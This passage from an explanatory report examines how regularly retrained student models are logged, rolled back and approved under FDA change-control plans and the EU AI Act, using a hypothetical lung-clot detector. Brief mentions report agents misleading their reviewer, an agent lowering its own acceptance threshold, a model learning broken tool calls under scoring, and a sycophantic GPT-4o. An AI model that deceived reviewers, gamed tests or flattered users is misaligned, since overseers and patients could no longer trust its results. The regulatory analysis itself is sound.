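A teacher model's name often doesn't identify its version. Chishti and colleagues cite research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, under the same model name. If a provider changes or retires a hosted teacher, the bank can't regenerate the old version's examples, so it has to save them beforehand. It can also run a fixed set of prompts through the teacher before each cycle to check whether the answers have changed.

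Keeping every version of a small student takes little storage. The weights of a 3-billion-parameter model take up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a year's 2,600 versions would need about 16 terabytes if each were stored in full. If each update is a LoRA adapter with less than 1% as many weights, they fit in about 160 gigabytes. Privacy rules may prevent a company from keeping customers' messages that long, in which case it may be unable to rebuild an old dataset exactly.

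An agent that runs the retraining loop shouldn't be able to edit these records, especially since some agents in Anthropic's experiments tried to mislead their reviewer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends logs that reveal any tampering.

Jiang and colleagues present a plan for such records but don't test it. They examined public documents on more than 20 models to see which update methods developers use, but didn't compare record-keeping or release rules. It's therefore unclear how many companies could trace a faulty example to every student model trained on it.

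A rollback can fail even if the old files were saved. If the bank's app has added a category since the last release, the old student will misroute messages that belong in it. Cisco reduces this risk by keeping each version's models, rules and logic together. The old version may also have faults, as OpenAI found when it restored a GPT-4o model that was still sycophantic. An operator can find such problems in advance by practicing the rollback and running the current tests on the version it plans to restore.

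## Advance approval of updates in FDA guidance and the EU AI Act

Most companies set their own release gates and decide who reads the training data. Makers of medical devices have less freedom, because a regulator has to authorize many devices before sale and often again before a significant change. If each review took three months, a company that retrained a model every week would have about 13 newer versions by the time the first was approved. The United States and the European Union therefore let regulators approve planned updates in advance. The maker describes the updates and the tests they must pass, and updates that follow the description need no new approval.

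Suppose a company sells hospitals a small language model that reads emergency doctors' notes and flags patients who may have a blood clot in the lungs and need a scan. Each week, a larger teacher model writes and labels new notes that resemble those of patients the student missed. The company fine-tunes the student on these notes and releases the updated version.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

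The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, calls the approved procedure a predetermined change control plan. Congress provided for such plans in a 2022 law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the maker of an approved device doesn't have to apply again for a change consistent with the plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

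The FDA's advice on writing a plan isn't binding. The agency issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024 and, according to the National Law Review, a new edition on August 18, 2025. Both editions recommend that a plan have the same three parts, which the 2024 edition explains in detail: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact.

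The description lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA advises makers to include only a few changes, all specific enough to test. These can include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, adding a limited new input such as the patient's age, or improving performance for one group of patients. The clot company might write that it will retrain weekly to catch more clots without raising the rate of false alarms.

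The protocol sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

| Component | What the maker decides in advance | Possible entry for the clot model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How to collect and label new data, and how to keep test data away from training | The teacher's version and prompts, plus a test set of real notes with scan results |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what starts a retraining | A LoRA adapter only, trained every Monday |
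| Testing | The measures, statistical tests and thresholds | Minimum scores for clots caught and patients correctly cleared |
| Release | How to install updates, inform users and monitor the device | A notice to each hospital and criteria for rollback |

Test data should represent the device's real patients, and the maker should generally collect them at different sites from the training data. The FDA mentions synthetic data as a possible way to reduce bias, but a test set of notes written by the teacher model would hardly meet these conditions.

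The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace. If the company compared the student only with last week's version and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, the student could lose 20 points in ten weeks. A comparison with the original would prevent this.

If a version misses a threshold, the maker should record the failure and not release the version. The maker can repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Pioneer's agent, by contrast, can lower its own acceptance threshold after seeing the results.

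The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, training the clot model on more notes about young patients might help it detect more of their clots but also lead to more of these patients having unnecessary scans.

### Automatic updates and local versions

A plan can cover updates that software releases by itself, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The maker has to say which changes are automatic, and the FDA suggests setting boundaries on them. The agency says devices that update this way are more complex and recommends that makers discuss them with it before applying.

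It's less clear whether a person has to approve each automatic update. When the FDA issued the 2024 edition, the agency's quality rules required makers to review and approve design changes and to record the approval. In February 2026, an international standard with substantially similar requirements replaced most of those rules. A maker might argue that approving the plan also approves every update made under it, but the 2024 edition doesn't settle the point. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after release, makers generally keep a device's model fixed after authorization and change it only through controlled updates.

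A plan can also allow different versions for different hospitals or patients if it explains which local conditions justify them. Testing a local version is harder because each site has less data. A hospital that confirmed 40 clots a year could measure a sensitivity (the share of clots caught) of 85% only to within about 11 percentage points.

A plan cannot cover changes to a device's intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains a patient monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the monitor can now predict instability. The company needs a new authorization before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing the predictions.

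### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, examines chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized it with a change plan under the number DEN220040. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe an update made under that plan.

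Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 when these data are missing. It had to meet the original device's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears) above 80%. For each measure $m$, it also had to satisfy

$$\text{lower confidence limit of }(m_2-m_1)>-0.10,$$

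so that the data ruled out a loss of 10 percentage points or more. Both versions analyzed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | 3.6 | −1.2 to 9.1 |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.7 |

Version 2 passed but changed few diagnoses. The published percentages imply that each version flagged 63 patients and that the two disagreed about ten, eight of whom version 2 got right. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 for the difference between the versions, which fits a comparison of how many patients each version flagged, not how many it got right. Comparing correct answers for the ten patients, eight against two, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could still be due to chance.

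The 10-point margin is wide for a device with a sensitivity of 41%. With enough test patients, a successor with a true sensitivity of 33% could pass. Using the same patients twice made the comparison more precise, but weekly retraining would use them 52 times a year. The developers could then gradually fit the model to those patients. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

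Few makers have a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices for 2024, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, only 15 plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 combined, so the studies probably counted devices or plans differently.

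Dabek and colleagues also found that, among devices with a plan for notifying users about updates, 70% planned to use changes to the labeling or instructions, and 33% planned to use messages in the software itself. Doctors are unlikely to reread the instructions each time if their software changes every week.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale, and the clot model would probably be one of them. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must show in a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the requirements.

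Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any such change. It exempts changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

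The Act doesn't define "continue to learn". The clot model's weights change only when the company installs a new version each week, so it may not count as a system that continues to learn. This probably matters little, because Article 3(23) excludes planned changes for every kind of system. A bigger uncertainty, noted in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, is how much detail the provider's description needs. The Act doesn't specify whether "weekly retraining on notes written by a language model" would be enough.

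Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose 100 patients have clots and the student flags 80. Doctors find 12 of the other 20, and the remaining eight patients go home without a scan. The hospital's records show 92 clots, so the student appears to catch 87% of clots instead of 80%. If the company trains the next version on those records, its training data will label the eight missed patients as healthy.

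This wording is a weaker fit for errors from a fixed teacher, since those errors don't depend on the student's outputs. Article 10 of the Act separately requires providers to examine training data for possible bias, and that data would seem to include the teacher's notes.

### Human oversight and monitoring

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it while it is in use. A doctor who can order a scan for a patient the system didn't flag has some of this control. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read the week's training data or approve the new weights. Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications, but doesn't require a person to sign off on each one. A company could therefore meet the Act's oversight rule and still release planned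 updates without human review.

After a system is released, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. Incident reports alone would be a poor way to detect a slow decline. *AEGIS* makes this point about the FDA's adverse event database, because gradual decline isn't a reportable event. If the clot model's sensitivity fell from 80% to 75%, it would miss five more clots in every 100, but no single case would show that the model had become worse.

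The high-risk rules don't apply yet. In July 2026, EU legislators adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission may also limit the Act's requirements for devices where existing device law protects patients equally well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to decide, so the exact rules for the clot model are not yet settled.

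EU device law has its own test for significant changes, and an update may require a new assessment under that test even if the AI Act exempts it. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to device law. Negotiations were still under way in late August 2026.

### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These providers must document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. The clot company fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model, so it has to know whether that makes it a provider too.

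Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much computing the original used, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A company above the threshold has to document only its own modification.

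Engineers estimate training compute as about six operations per parameter and token. For a student with 8 billion parameters that originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is

$$\tfrac13\times 6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=2.4\times10^{23}.$$

If the teacher writes 5 million tokens a week, one round of fine-tuning takes about $2.4\times10^{17}$ operations. Under the Act, the computing used to write synthetic data counts toward the training total for the most capable models. If the same rule applied here, a teacher with a trillion parameters would add about $10^{19}$ operations a week. Even then, the company would need about 450 years of weekly updates to reach the threshold.

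The clot company therefore doesn't become the provider of a general-purpose model, but it is still the provider of the diagnostic system it sells and has to meet the high-risk requirements regardless of who made the base model. Under Article 25, a hospital that bought the software and substantially modified it would take over those duties for the new version.

### Replacing the teacher

Suppose the company hosting the teacher retires it, and the clot company has to use another. In the United States, the consequences depend on how the approved plan specifies the teacher. If the protocol lists only one version, the company can no longer follow the plan, which the FDA treats as a deviation. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new authorization, and selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal.

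One of the FDA's examples comes close to this case. A manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding what condition a patient really has. The manufacturer needs a new authorization, even though its plan covered the retraining. According to the FDA, a reference standard can also be used to label training data. If the teacher's labels serve as the reference standard, replacing the teacher resembles the change in the example. The resemblance is weaker if the labels come from scan results and the teacher only writes the text.

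The company could try to plan for a replacement by having its protocol accept any teacher whose labels match the scan results for at least 95% of 1,000 real notes. The FDA's 2024 text doesn't discuss teacher models, so it's unclear whether the agency would accept such a clause. The text also doesn't cover cases where a supplier changes the teacher without changing its name, and the company could then depart from its plan without knowing it.

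Under the EU AI Act, a planned replacement isn't a substantial modification. An unplanned one is substantial only if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, and the company would be the first to judge this. If the new student did as well as the old one on every test, the company could argue that the system's compliance hadn't changed. But a new teacher can pass on traits that those tests don't measure, especially if it shares a base model with the student. The Act doesn't specify what evidence would rule out such traits.

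The clot company may not have a right to be told when its teacher changes, either. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that integrate the models into their own systems. A teacher that only writes training examples isn't part of the finished system, so this duty may not apply. The company would do better to have its contract require notice of changes.

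### Faster repairs and unforeseen faults

The article *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that such plans let makers improve devices with real-world data without applying for approval each time. Under such a plan, a known weakness in the clot model could last a week instead of several months. Advance approval also sets the tests before anyone has seen the results, so neither a manager under commercial pressure nor an agent rewarded for passing can relax them for a promising candidate. This only helps if the regulator demands good tests, because a weak threshold would apply to every update under the plan.

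Freyer and colleagues object that a change plan covers only changes the maker can anticipate, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them. They add that US experience shows a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. They support change plans but don't think the plans resolve the conflict between rules written for fixed devices and models meant to keep changing.

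The objection applies to repairs as well as improvements. When Composer learned to make broken tool calls, Cursor had to change how its pipeline scored them. If a similar fault appeared in the clot model, the company might have to change its training method in a way the plan didn't cover. The company would then need a new authorization, so advance approval would speed up routine retraining but not the repair of an unexpected fault. In the meantime, the company could restore an earlier version. The FDA says a plan might include criteria for such a rollback, but doesn't require them.
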